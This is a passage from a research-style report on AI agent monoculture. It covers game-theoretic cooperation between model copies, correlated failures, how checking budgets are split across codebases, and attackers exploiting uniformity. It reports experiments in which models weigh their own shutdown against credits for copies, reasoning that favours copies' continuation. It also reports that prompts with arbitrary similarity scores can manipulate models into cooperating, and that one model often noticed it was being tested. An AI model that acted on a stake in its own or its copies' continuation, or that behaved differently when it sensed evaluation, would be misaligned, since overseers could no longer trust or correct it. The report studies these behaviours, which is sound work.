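The models' written reasoning resembles the philosophical dispute. Models that cooperated mostly argued that cooperating would earn them more points, and rarely appealed to the joint total. When told that the other agent was 100% similar, GPT 5.4 mini concluded that both would see that defecting is better and would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same argument in some responses, which may help explain why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores.

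*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other agent's decisions matched their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. A shared codebase mattered to these models as evidence of matching decisions and had little effect of its own.

### An equilibrium for similar agents

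Kundu and colleagues formalized this reasoning as the *b-similarity equilibrium*, where *b* is the probability that another agent would make the same change of strategy as you. A strategy that everyone uses is in equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by switching, given that each of the others would also switch with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. When *b* is 1, all agents switch together, so only the best common strategy is stable.

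Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose both agents defect and one considers cooperating. The other would join in with probability *b*, so the switch earns 2*b* on average, which beats 1 if *b* is above one half. Now suppose both cooperate and one considers defecting. That would earn 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2*b*, which beats 2 only if *b* is below one half. Cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium above 50% similarity, and defection the only one below it. (With the payoffs from Oesterheld's table, the same calculation puts the threshold at a third.)

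The concept predicts some of the models' behaviour well. At its highest reasoning level, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation at a score of about 50%. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10, the predicted threshold fell to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%.

Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong. Let *R* be the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game, and *n* the number of agents. In any b-similarity equilibrium, each agent gets at least as much as it would if everyone used the best common strategy, minus

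*R*(1 − *b*^(*n* − 1)).

The term *b*^(*n* − 1) is the probability that all the other agents would join a switch. This report used the formula to calculate the following limits. With two agents, *R* = 3 and 95% similarity, the possible loss is at most 0.15 points. With 100 agents at the same similarity, the limit rises to more than 99% of *R*, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. Raising similarity to 99.9% lowers the limit to about 9% of *R*. Large groups therefore have a reason to prefer exact copies to near-copies, apart from verification costs.

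This bound is a worst case, and many games do better. In a three-player game where each player can contribute to a shared pot, the predicted threshold for cooperation is still 50%. The models cooperated less than predicted. Gemini cooperated at high rates from a score of 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. For values of *b* between 0 and 1, some games have no b-similarity equilibrium.

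### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score can justify cooperation only if it reflects how the other agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models pay attention to this by telling five of them where the score came from. The sources included tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, as well as random coin tosses and die rolls unrelated to either agent.

Gemini and Claude also cooperated in response to the random scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. In the earlier experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone who can put a number into such a model's prompt might therefore get it to cooperate without resembling it.

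Wording mattered too. Gemma stopped cooperating when 80% similarity was described as a 20% difference. With this wording, it cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude defected at every level of difference.

Letting models judge similarity for themselves did not solve the problem. Kundu and colleagues showed each model another model's answers and explanations and asked how alike the two were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models' answers often disagreed. When given similarity scores based on actual agreement, the models defected almost every time, for an average payoff of 1.02, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. When they used their own judgements, they rated similarity much higher than their answers supported, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

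Similarity is a weak substitute for verification. A cryptographic hash or hardware attestation is evidence about the other agent's code, while the value of a questionnaire score depends on how closely the questionnaire relates to the decision at hand. Enforceable agreements may also work better than similarity. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde compares several ways to support cooperation on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Agents that could agree on payments tied to each other's actions scored 0.80 on average, compared with 0.07 for agents without support. In another study, which used somewhat different models, agents given similarity scores based on moral or personality tests reached about 0.72 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

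Cooperation among copies can also run against the interests of the people who deployed them.

### When copies need to choose differently

Acting alike is a disadvantage in *anti-coordination games*, where agents do best by making different choices. Suppose two copies of a delivery agent must each pick one of two loading bays, and lose time if they pick the same one. If their code has no randomness and they receive the same inputs, they will pick the same bay every time. If each tosses its own coin, they will pick the same bay half the time. If one copy knows it is number one and the other knows it is number two, they can always pick different bays.

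*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same input get the lowest possible payoff when the game rewards different choices, and the highest possible payoff when it rewards matching ones. If both users instead pick at random among *n* options, they choose differently with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 99% with 100 options but only 50% with two.

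They illustrate the cost with two firms that use AI to screen the same job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's agent can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If the two agents study different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same ones, the figure falls to 69%. Each agent does its job equally well in both cases, but when they study different documents, the firms make offers to partly different people, so each can be more selective and still fill its posts.

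Learning may not solve this problem for copies. In the *hawk–dove game*, two agents compete for something worth 2 (the payoffs here are illustrative). Two doves share it and get 1 each, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and lose 1 each. If the agents settle into different roles, one hawk and one dove, they average 1 each. In another equilibrium, both act as hawks half the time, so they fight in a quarter of their meetings and average only 0.5 each. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (2021) notes that in earlier models, two separate populations end up in different roles from almost any starting point.

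*The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn by gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust an agent's parameters in the direction that raises its payoff. Two agents that start with the same parameters in a symmetric game make the same adjustment at every step, so they never learn to act differently from each other. Karuturi and colleagues prove that such agents end up in the worse, mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium is unstable for agents that differ, but they also derive a threshold below which differences in design are too small for agents to escape it. They found substantial losses in experiments with simple learning agents, with language models in repeated hawk–dove games, and with simulated firms deciding how much to produce.

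Copies that learn separately from different experiences would start to differ, perhaps enough to escape the trap, but then checking one copy would no longer fully verify the others.

Reasoning from similarity offers another way out of hawk–dove. Agents that count on acting alike would both play dove and get 1 each. Kundu and colleagues found something similar in Chicken, a game where two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Most models normally swerved about 90% of the time, but often swerved every time when the prompt included a similarity score. Similarity doesn't solve the loading-bay problem, because no shared choice is good there and the copies need something that tells them apart.

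*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that whatever leads identical agents to act differently can come from outside them or from a random process inside them. Roles are an example of an outside source. In the experiment reported in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, people matched within a single group stayed close to the mixed equilibrium of a hawk–dove game. When the researchers divided the same people into two groups and matched them across groups, play moved clearly toward each group taking a different role. Copies of an agent could likewise use serial numbers or assigned roles to act differently without a second codebase.

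Adding randomness to an agent is easy, but it can make simulating the agent less useful, as in the trust game. A developer could reduce this problem by randomising choices such as which loading bay to use, while keeping the agent's handling of money deterministic.

### Matching and differing in practice

Ballestero and colleagues also measured how well copies can give matching or different answers when they can't communicate. They gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a flower. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group was rewarded for giving the same answer as another participant, and a third for giving a different one. The models received these goals as instructions, while the people could earn a $1 bonus. The researchers queried each model 50 times per task and condition, collecting 28,800 responses.

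The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies gave matching answers far more often than people did, which could spare them much negotiation over conventions. They were also much worse than people at giving different answers when they were supposed to. Replacing one of two copies with a different model cut unwanted matches from 27% to 8%, a benefit of variety unrelated to flaws in the code. Results varied widely between models. When they were supposed to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer only 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma3-27B did so 93% of the time.

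The models generally understood the task. When copies had to give different answers, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure, but copies can easily settle on the same obscure answer. They were also able to come up with alternatives. When asked to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time.

Other remedies were less effective or had side effects. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced unwanted matches but also made copies worse at matching when they needed to. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself led it to write more about randomising, but lowered unwanted matches by only two percentage points. Even when each copy was given the persona of a different human participant, the models did much worse than people. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so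 newer ones may randomise better.

### How models treat their own copies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model may cooperate with its copy because it cares what happens to the copy or because it expects to gain. Perrault and Wilder (2026) try to separate these motives in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They placed three models in a simulated world where each model earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits per round for upkeep, and is shut down if its balance drops below zero. Each model chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would see the choice.

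Two descriptions of the other model differed in one word. Both said that it had an exact duplicate of the first model's context so far, but one called it a "continuation" and the other a "fork". Under both descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for the other model as highly as credits for itself. When it could give the other model 10,000 credits by accepting its own shutdown, it usually did so for a "continuation" and almost never for a "fork". It was also often willing to let its continuation be shut down in return for 100 credits, as if the two shared one account and only the total mattered.

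Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost everyone. It usually accepted its own shutdown to keep another model running, whether or not that model was a copy. The main exception was a model described as spending spare credits on video games. GLM 5.3 behaved more like Sol. Both gave more to unrelated models when future partners would see their choices, which suggests that reputation was part of their motive.

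Perrault and Wilder also told the models that they were in an evaluation, that it would run many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits per model. This should favour cooperation between copies, since each can expect the others to choose as it does. Fable began to value credits for its copies above credits for other models, but Sol and GLM became more selfish, even toward copies. This result fits poorly with the idea that Sol and GLM cooperate because they can predict what a copy will do.

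The results may not carry over to other settings. Perrault and Wilder stress that current models' behaviour depends heavily on how a task is framed, and the simulated world was plainly artificial. In the basic version, GLM's reasoning referred to a test or simulation in 19% of sampled responses.

If one word can change how an agent treats an exact duplicate, evaluators can't infer its behaviour toward copies from tests with different agents. They would have to test copies together, under several descriptions of their relationship. A monoculture makes this easier in one respect, because a single codebase has only one pairing to test.

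## What a shared flaw costs, and when diversity is worth its price

Copies of a codebase share its flaws. This doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures, but it clusters them, so long quiet periods end with many failures at once.

### How correlation bunches failures

Suppose each of *N* copies fails on a given day with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is *Np* whatever the correlation, but the variance is

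*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) derives this formula for AI agents that compete for a limited resource. The first part, *Np*(1 − *p*), is the variance for independent failures. Correlation adds a term for every pair of copies, and a large population has far more pairs than copies, so even a weak correlation has a large effect on the variance.

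The table shows the result for 1,000 copies that each fail with probability 1%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures typically is from its average.

| Correlation | Average failures | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent copies | Average failures beyond the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
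| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 9.9 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 | 9.8 |

The fourth column uses a formula from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). At a correlation of *r* = 0.1, the failure rate of 1,000 copies varies as much as that of about ten independent ones. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent copies can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes the same point about trading agents in financial markets, where adding agents shrinks only part of the variance in their average behaviour.

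The last column assumes that a support team can deal with 20 failures a day, and counts the failures it can't deal with. It needs an assumption about how the failures are correlated, which comes from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). With probability *r* all the copies share one outcome, so all fail or none do, and otherwise they fail independently. (The figures in the table are calculated here.)

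The same correlation can go with very different chances of a disaster. Under the shared-outcome assumption with *r* at 0.1, more than half of the copies fail on about 1 day in 1,000. If each day instead has its own failure rate, drawn from a smooth (beta) distribution with the same average and correlation, more than half fail on roughly 1 day in 20,000. To estimate the chance of a disaster, an insurer would need to know what causes the failures as well as how often two copies fail together.

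### When failing together does more harm

If each failure costs $1,000 no matter how many other copies fail, failures among the 1,000 copies cost their owner an average of $10,000 a day, however correlated they are. An owner who cares only about the average has no reason to pay for variety. Correlation matters to this owner only if failures that happen together do more harm than the same failures spread out.

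That is the case when the ability to respond is limited, as with the support team, when losses could bankrupt whoever has to pay for them, or when agents act as backups for each other. Suppose three agents vote on each decision and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the error rate of a correlated group as (1 − *r*) times the independent rate plus *r* times the rate for one agent. If *r* is 0.1, the majority is wrong about 0.13% of the time, more than four times as often as with independent errors.

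By the same paper's formula, eleven agents that each have a 5% error rate would have a combined error rate of about 5% at a correlation of 0.99, hardly better than a single agent. The paper's conclusion that they would make only 3.4 errors per million decisions at about that correlation is therefore wrong.

Correlated failures can also reduce harm when one failure does as much damage as many. Suppose 1,000 copies hold the same secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 99.996% if they fail independently, but only 1% if their failures are perfectly correlated. A single repair may also fix every copy, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

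When agents share a limited resource, correlated requests can make overload more or less frequent. Mori and Johnson argue that correlation makes it more likely. In one of their settings, four agents each request a unit half the time, and only two units are available. Independent agents overload the system 31% of the time, and perfectly correlated agents would overload it 50% of the time. But if 1,000 agents each make a request 10% of the time and the system can serve 100, independent agents overload it in about 47% of rounds, usually by only a few requests. Perfectly correlated agents overload it in only 10% of rounds, but by 900 requests each time, which raises the average excess per round from about 4 requests to 90. (The figures for correlated agents and for the larger population are calculated here.) Whether correlation is harmful in the larger population depends on whether a small overload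 does nearly as much damage as a large one.

### The capital needed for a fleet

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulate a fleet of AI agents that handle customer operations and occasionally cause financial losses. They then ask, as a bank supervisor would, how much capital the owner would need per agent to cover losses at the 99% level, meaning roughly all but the worst 1% of outcomes.

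| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on one shared model | $782 |

The expected loss is $59 per agent. In a large fleet of independent agents, good luck for some offsets bad luck for others, so the capital needed per agent falls toward that figure. With a shared model, it stays about five times as high as in the independent fleet. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative and don't come from any real deployment.

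Even on these figures, the shared fleet needs only about a third as much capital per agent as a single agent does, because many losses are still independent. The shared model adds $629 per agent, or about $161,000 for the whole fleet. Capital is also set aside, not spent. If holding it costs 10% a year, the shared model costs the owner about $16,000 a year. To bring the figure down to $153, the owner would need 256 models with unrelated failures, each with its own full check. (The cost of holding the capital is an illustration and isn't in the paper.)

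Nagaraj and Lee also prove that a common shock leaves a minimum level of risk however large the fleet grows. To use invented figures, suppose a flaw has a 0.5% chance of being triggered, which would cost every agent $10,000. Other losses are independent and average $50 per agent, so the expected loss is $100 per agent. In a very large fleet, the other losses average out, but the flaw is triggered in half of the worst 1% of outcomes. The average loss in those outcomes is therefore about $5,050 per agent, whether there are 10,000 agents or 10 million.

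In their model, the owner can lower this minimum for harm that can't be undone only by taking the dangerous ability away from the agents or by reducing the share of agents exposed to the common event. Halving the exposed share helps as much as preventing half of the extra harm the event causes. Moving agents to a second codebase reduces the exposed share only if that codebase doesn't react to the same event.

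### Splitting a checking budget

Variety affects training costs and also spreads the checking budget thinner, because money spent checking one codebase isn't available for another. Unlike deliberate betrayal in the trust game, accidental flaws don't become rarer as the stakes rise, so the risk they pose depends on how well checkers can find them with the available budget.

Suppose evaluators divide a budget *B* equally over *K* codebases, and each codebase runs an equal share of the agents. Before any checks, every codebase has a serious flaw. Each unit of spending on a codebase leaves about 37% (1/e) of the findable risk that was there before. But with probability *f* the codebase has a flaw that no check will find. The chance that a codebase is still flawed after its check is then

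*f* + (1 − *f*)e^(−*B*/*K*).

If flaws in different codebases are independent, the chance that all of them are flawed is this figure raised to the power *K*. (This model and the results below are calculated here and don't come from the literature.)

In the first case, checks can find every flaw, so *f* is 0, and the budget is 5. A single codebase then has a 0.67% chance of being flawed. With five codebases, each gets one unit of checking and has a 37% chance of being flawed. The chance that all five are flawed is still 0.67%, because their separate probabilities multiply to the same figure as for the single codebase. Variety doesn't reduce the chance of total failure here, and it makes each agent much less reliable.

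Now suppose that *f* is 1% and the budget is 25. A single codebase has a 1% chance of being flawed, almost entirely from flaws that checks can't find. With five codebases, the chance for each rises only to 1.7%, while the chance that all five are flawed falls to about one in a billion.

The two cases differ in what the last part of the budget achieves. In the second case, the first ten units find nearly everything that can be found in a single codebase, so the other fifteen do far more good when evaluators spend them on alternatives. Diversity is therefore worth paying for only when further checks of the main codebase have stopped finding serious flaws but some risk remains.

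It also matters how many codebases have to fail before serious harm follows.

| Serious harm follows if | *f* = 0, *B* = 5: one codebase | *f* = 0, *B* = 5: five codebases | *f* = 1%, *B* = 25: one codebase | *f* = 1%, *B* = 25: five codebases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All codebases are flawed | 0.67% | 0.67% | 1% | about 1 in a billion |
| Most codebases are flawed | 0.67% | 26% | 1% | 1 in 22,000 |
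| Any codebase is flawed | 0.67% | 90% | 1% | 8% |

With the larger budget, five codebases protect well against losing most agents, for instance when hospitals need at least half of their scheduling agents to keep working. They are worse than one codebase when a single flawed agent can do all the damage, as with the shared secret.

### If the codebases share flaws

The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if flaws are independent. The next table keeps *f* at 1% and the budget at 25, and adds a column for codebases whose flaws have a correlation of 0.1, calculated with the formula from *The Six Sigma Agent*.

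| Codebases | Chance that each is flawed | Chance that all are flawed, if independent | Chance that all are flawed, if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1.00% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 920 |
| 3 | 1.02% | 1 in 930,000 | 1 in 980 |
| 5 | 1.67% | 1 in 780 million | 1 in 600 |
| 10 | 9.13% | 1 in 25 billion | 1 in 110 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, five codebases are more than a million times as likely to all fail as they would be if their failures were independent. A second codebase still cuts the risk of total failure by a factor of nine, but a third adds very little, and beyond three the risk rises again because each codebase is checked less thoroughly. If the correlation is above 0.6, five codebases are more likely to fail together than a single well-checked one is to fail.

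Even with independent flaws, the case for each further codebase weakens quickly. Suppose the failure of all agents at once does some extra harm, beyond the sum of the individual failures. In this example, a second codebase is worthwhile even if the extra harm is tiny, at less than a thousandth of that sum. A third is worthwhile only if the extra harm is at least 2.4 times the sum, and a fourth only if it is about 1,600 times the sum. (This comparison leaves out the harm from losing some codebases but not all.)

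There is good evidence that separately written programs do not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program and found that their programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification, for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial set of 200 tests. The researchers then ran each of these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

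Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different models in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues still found a benefit from variety. When they took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. But one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of all failures in the experiment, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173 (calculated from their figures). Voting was therefore very good at containing one bad program but much less good at removing a mistake that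 several programs shared. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

The same pattern probably holds for agents. Variety protects well against one developer's mistake but poorly against errors caused by an ambiguous specification or by training data that every developer uses. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise found that giving one of two agents a model from a different vendor weakened the link between their failures but did not remove it.

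Agents can create a common risk even when they share no code. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for agents that run different models but react to each other, and react more strongly under stress. As an illustration, suppose each agent's own losses average $50, and each agent also takes on a fixed fraction of the others' average loss, for instance by copying their trades. If that fraction is normally a fifth, the average loss settles at $62.50. If it rises to four fifths under stress, the average loss settles at $250, however many agents there are and however different their models. According to Nagaraj and Lee, it helps to split the agents into groups that react only to their own members and face separate conditions, or to design them so that they don't rely on each other more under stress.

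### A better algorithm that makes everyone worse off

The harms described so far come from failures, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that uniformity can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. A firm can rank applicants with its own evaluators or with an algorithm its rival can also use. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the firms' own evaluators make independent errors.

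Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better applicants on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The firm that hires second then benefits from an independent ranking, because the shared ranking leaves it only the second choice. The second condition is that a firm does better when the rival hiring before it is less accurate, since that rival is more likely to leave a good applicant behind.

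A small example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose there are three applicants, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A firm's own evaluators put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires. (The figures are calculated here with the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use.)

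| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluators** | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | $127,700 | $123,600 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does, but when both switch, each ends up with $500 less than if neither had. A firm that switches gets a more accurate ranking but leaves weaker applicants for its rival. When both have switched, the second firm to hire also no longer has an independent opinion.

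The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and a slightly more accurate algorithm would remove it. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find a much larger gap in a model with many firms. If each firm estimates every applicant independently, and very large errors are rare enough, the market hires almost exactly the best people, even though each estimate is poor. If the firms share one estimate, its errors persist however many firms there are. But firms in this model can't choose between a shared and an independent estimate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a hiring market with self-interested firms, proves a limit on how large the loss can be, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

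### The case against the critics

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against most objections. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The two accept that planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest, but they don't think the comparison proves that a single algorithm is bad. They argue that the harm has to follow from how the algorithm is used.

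They first argue against the worry that a person rejected by one algorithm will be shut out everywhere. When the number of jobs is fixed, they reply, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. An applicant who comes second at one firm can be first in line at the next. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, and it may or may not make the exclusion of a whole social group more likely.

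They also point out that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other problems easier to find and correct, because outcomes follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes depend on how they interact and on the order in which firms hire.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that independent algorithms bring in more information, but give three reasons to discount it. First, different algorithms tend to make similar errors because their training data overlap. Second, firms that can gain from independent information have a reason to seek it out, and when they can choose freely, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable and usually much closer to it. Third, a developer could combine many algorithms into one. In their simulations of hiring, a single algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate algorithms did almost as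 well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They concede that building such a combination may be impractical, since someone still has to produce every estimate.

### What carries over from hiring to agents

The warning about analogies applies to AI agents too. Whether a million identical agents are dangerous depends on how they fail together and how much extra harm that does, and we can't learn either of those things by comparing the agents to a blighted field.

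The point about audits carries over almost unchanged and is close to the argument from shared checking costs, but it applies only to flaws that an audit can find. In the budget model, concentrating the audits on one codebase reduces the part of the risk that shrinks with spending but does not change *f*.

The argument from a fixed number of jobs does not apply to agent failures. Rejecting one applicant leaves the job open for another, but the total number of failures isn't fixed, so a shared flaw can cause a thousand of them at once without preventing any elsewhere.

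Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox carries over only where agents compete for things that one party alone can have, such as employees, houses or undervalued shares. If two companies use the same agent to write unrelated software, one company's success takes nothing from the other, and a more accurate agent benefits both. Their point that whoever chooses a common agent ignores part of the harm that choice does to others holds more widely. A new customer makes any joint failure a little larger, but also makes checks cheaper for everyone else, an effect absent from the hiring model. The market will be too uniform if the first effect is larger than the second, and too varied if it is smaller.

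Peng and Garg's result can even reverse when the things under evaluation are agents. In their model, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is high enough, and firms raise their standards because places are limited. Certificates of safety are not limited in this way. If ten independent evaluators each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, a developer who asks all ten has a 65% chance of finding one who will approve the flawed agent. Independent evaluators protect clients only if the developer can't hide the nine other verdicts. (This example is an extension of their model.)

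The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling concerns exploration, the willingness to try uncertain options. In one of their models, people choose in turn between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a good option that starts with bad luck may never be tried again. If separate groups keep their own records, some group is likely to keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, society fails to identify the better option more often when everyone shares one record.

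This applies directly to the choice between codebases. Suppose one codebase fails 1% of the time and another 2%, and evaluators test each of them 100 times. The better codebase shows more failures than its rival about 18% of the time. Clients who share all their results will then choose the worse one. In most of these cases they will discover the mistake as failures mount up, but about 6% of the time the better codebase starts with three or more failures and trails its rival. The rival's record then settles near 2%, and clients will probably never go back. (The percentages are calculated here.)

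Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness, or enough variety in what people want, can prevent this. Clients could therefore share their results and still avoid it if a few kept using less common codebases.

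## Why attackers gain from uniformity too

A shared flaw does more damage when somebody is looking for it. Finding a way to make an agent misbehave takes work, but an attacker who succeeds against one copy can usually do the same to the others. A common codebase therefore makes agents easier to attack as well as to check. If an attack takes effort *A* to develop and works on *n* copies, the effort per copy is *A*/*n*, just as a shared full check takes *C*/*n* per encounter.

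Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research based an account of online crime on this kind of saving. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted ones, which take separate effort for each victim. The rewards of a scalable attack grow in proportion to the number of victims while its costs grow more slowly, so, Herley says in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "you attack everyone as often as possible". Targeted attackers need victims who are worth more than average, so they ignore most people. By the same logic, rarity makes an agent an unattractive target if it handles ordinary sums, but won't protect it if it manages a fortune.

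Attackers also have two advantages. A single attacker can keep everything it earns from its analysis, while clients have to agree to share the cost of a check, and some may refuse to pay. An attacker also needs to find only one serious flaw, while evaluators have to rule out all of them.

### The debate over Windows

Security researchers first argued about these risks in connection with Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) described how worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach all of them. Geer and his colleagues therefore wanted a mix of different computers, and proposed that no operating system should run more than half of the machines in a government or critical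 industry.

A trade association whose members objected to Microsoft's practices commissioned the report, according to The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*. The association said that it and the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer and colleagues blamed uniformity on lock-in, meaning Microsoft made it hard for customers to leave. They also foresaw that identity checks could make lock-in worse. Microsoft was planning a "trusted computing" system, based on the same idea as the hardware attestation that can now identify an agent's software. Geer and colleagues feared that Microsoft's email program would then connect only to Microsoft's own servers, in the name of security. A dominant agent developer could do something similar by letting its agents deal only with attested copies of themselves. Customers would then have a reason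 to choose that codebase even if full checks took no effort.

Two years later, Geer argued in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005) that an organisation must choose between embracing uniformity, because identical machines allow consistent risk management, and fleeing it in order to survive. Geer illustrated the danger with a firm of 5,000 computer users, assuming that any infection that gets in spreads to everyone. If each user has a chance *x* of letting one in, the firm escapes with probability (1 − *x*)^5,000, which is one half when *x* is about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 users, the probability of escape is one half when *x* is about 1 in 144,000.

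The same arithmetic shows what a second system could achieve. Suppose half of the 5,000 users switch to a different one, and no infection can cross between the two. The chance of some infection is still 50%, but the chance of losing every computer falls to about 9%, and the average share of computers lost falls from 50% to 29%. (This extension isn't in Geer's article. It assumes that both systems are equally easy to infect.)

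Geer also cited a George Mason University simulation in which the risk rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of connected computers. If that figure is right, the 50% cap proposed in 2003 was too high. In *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007), Geer described the choice as a trade-off between ease of management and vulnerability. Identical machines may be easy enough to manage that automation can protect them all, but the protection has to be flawless.

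In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, still considered monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the argument against it.

Schneier first objected that computers with the same operating system are not as alike as potatoes of the same variety. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers differed in their antivirus software, firewalls and settings. This objection is weaker for AI agents. Clients can reuse a full check only if the agents match in everything the result depends on, so shared checking tends to remove the differences that slowed the worm. An identity check may even help an attacker by confirming that a target is a copy of an agent they have already studied.

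The argument also understated the drawbacks of diversity. Schneier thought a single operating system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by people with less expertise. The same is true of codebases when evaluators lack the budget to check several well.

Schneier also objected that two systems provide little diversity, and that a network running both is open to attacks on either. The objection is strong if one breach exposes everything. But in Geer's firm, where an infection destroys only computers of one kind, a second system greatly reduces the chance of losing every computer.

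### The debate since 2010

Later work has not settled the debate. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, accept that large providers are often better at security, but argue that they also attract more attacks. In one of their examples, a small organisation stops 75% of attacks and a large provider stops 99.9%. If the small organisation would face one attack on its own, it is safer with the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287. A client who switches to a popular, well-checked agent is likewise exposed to the attacks that the agent's popularity attracts.

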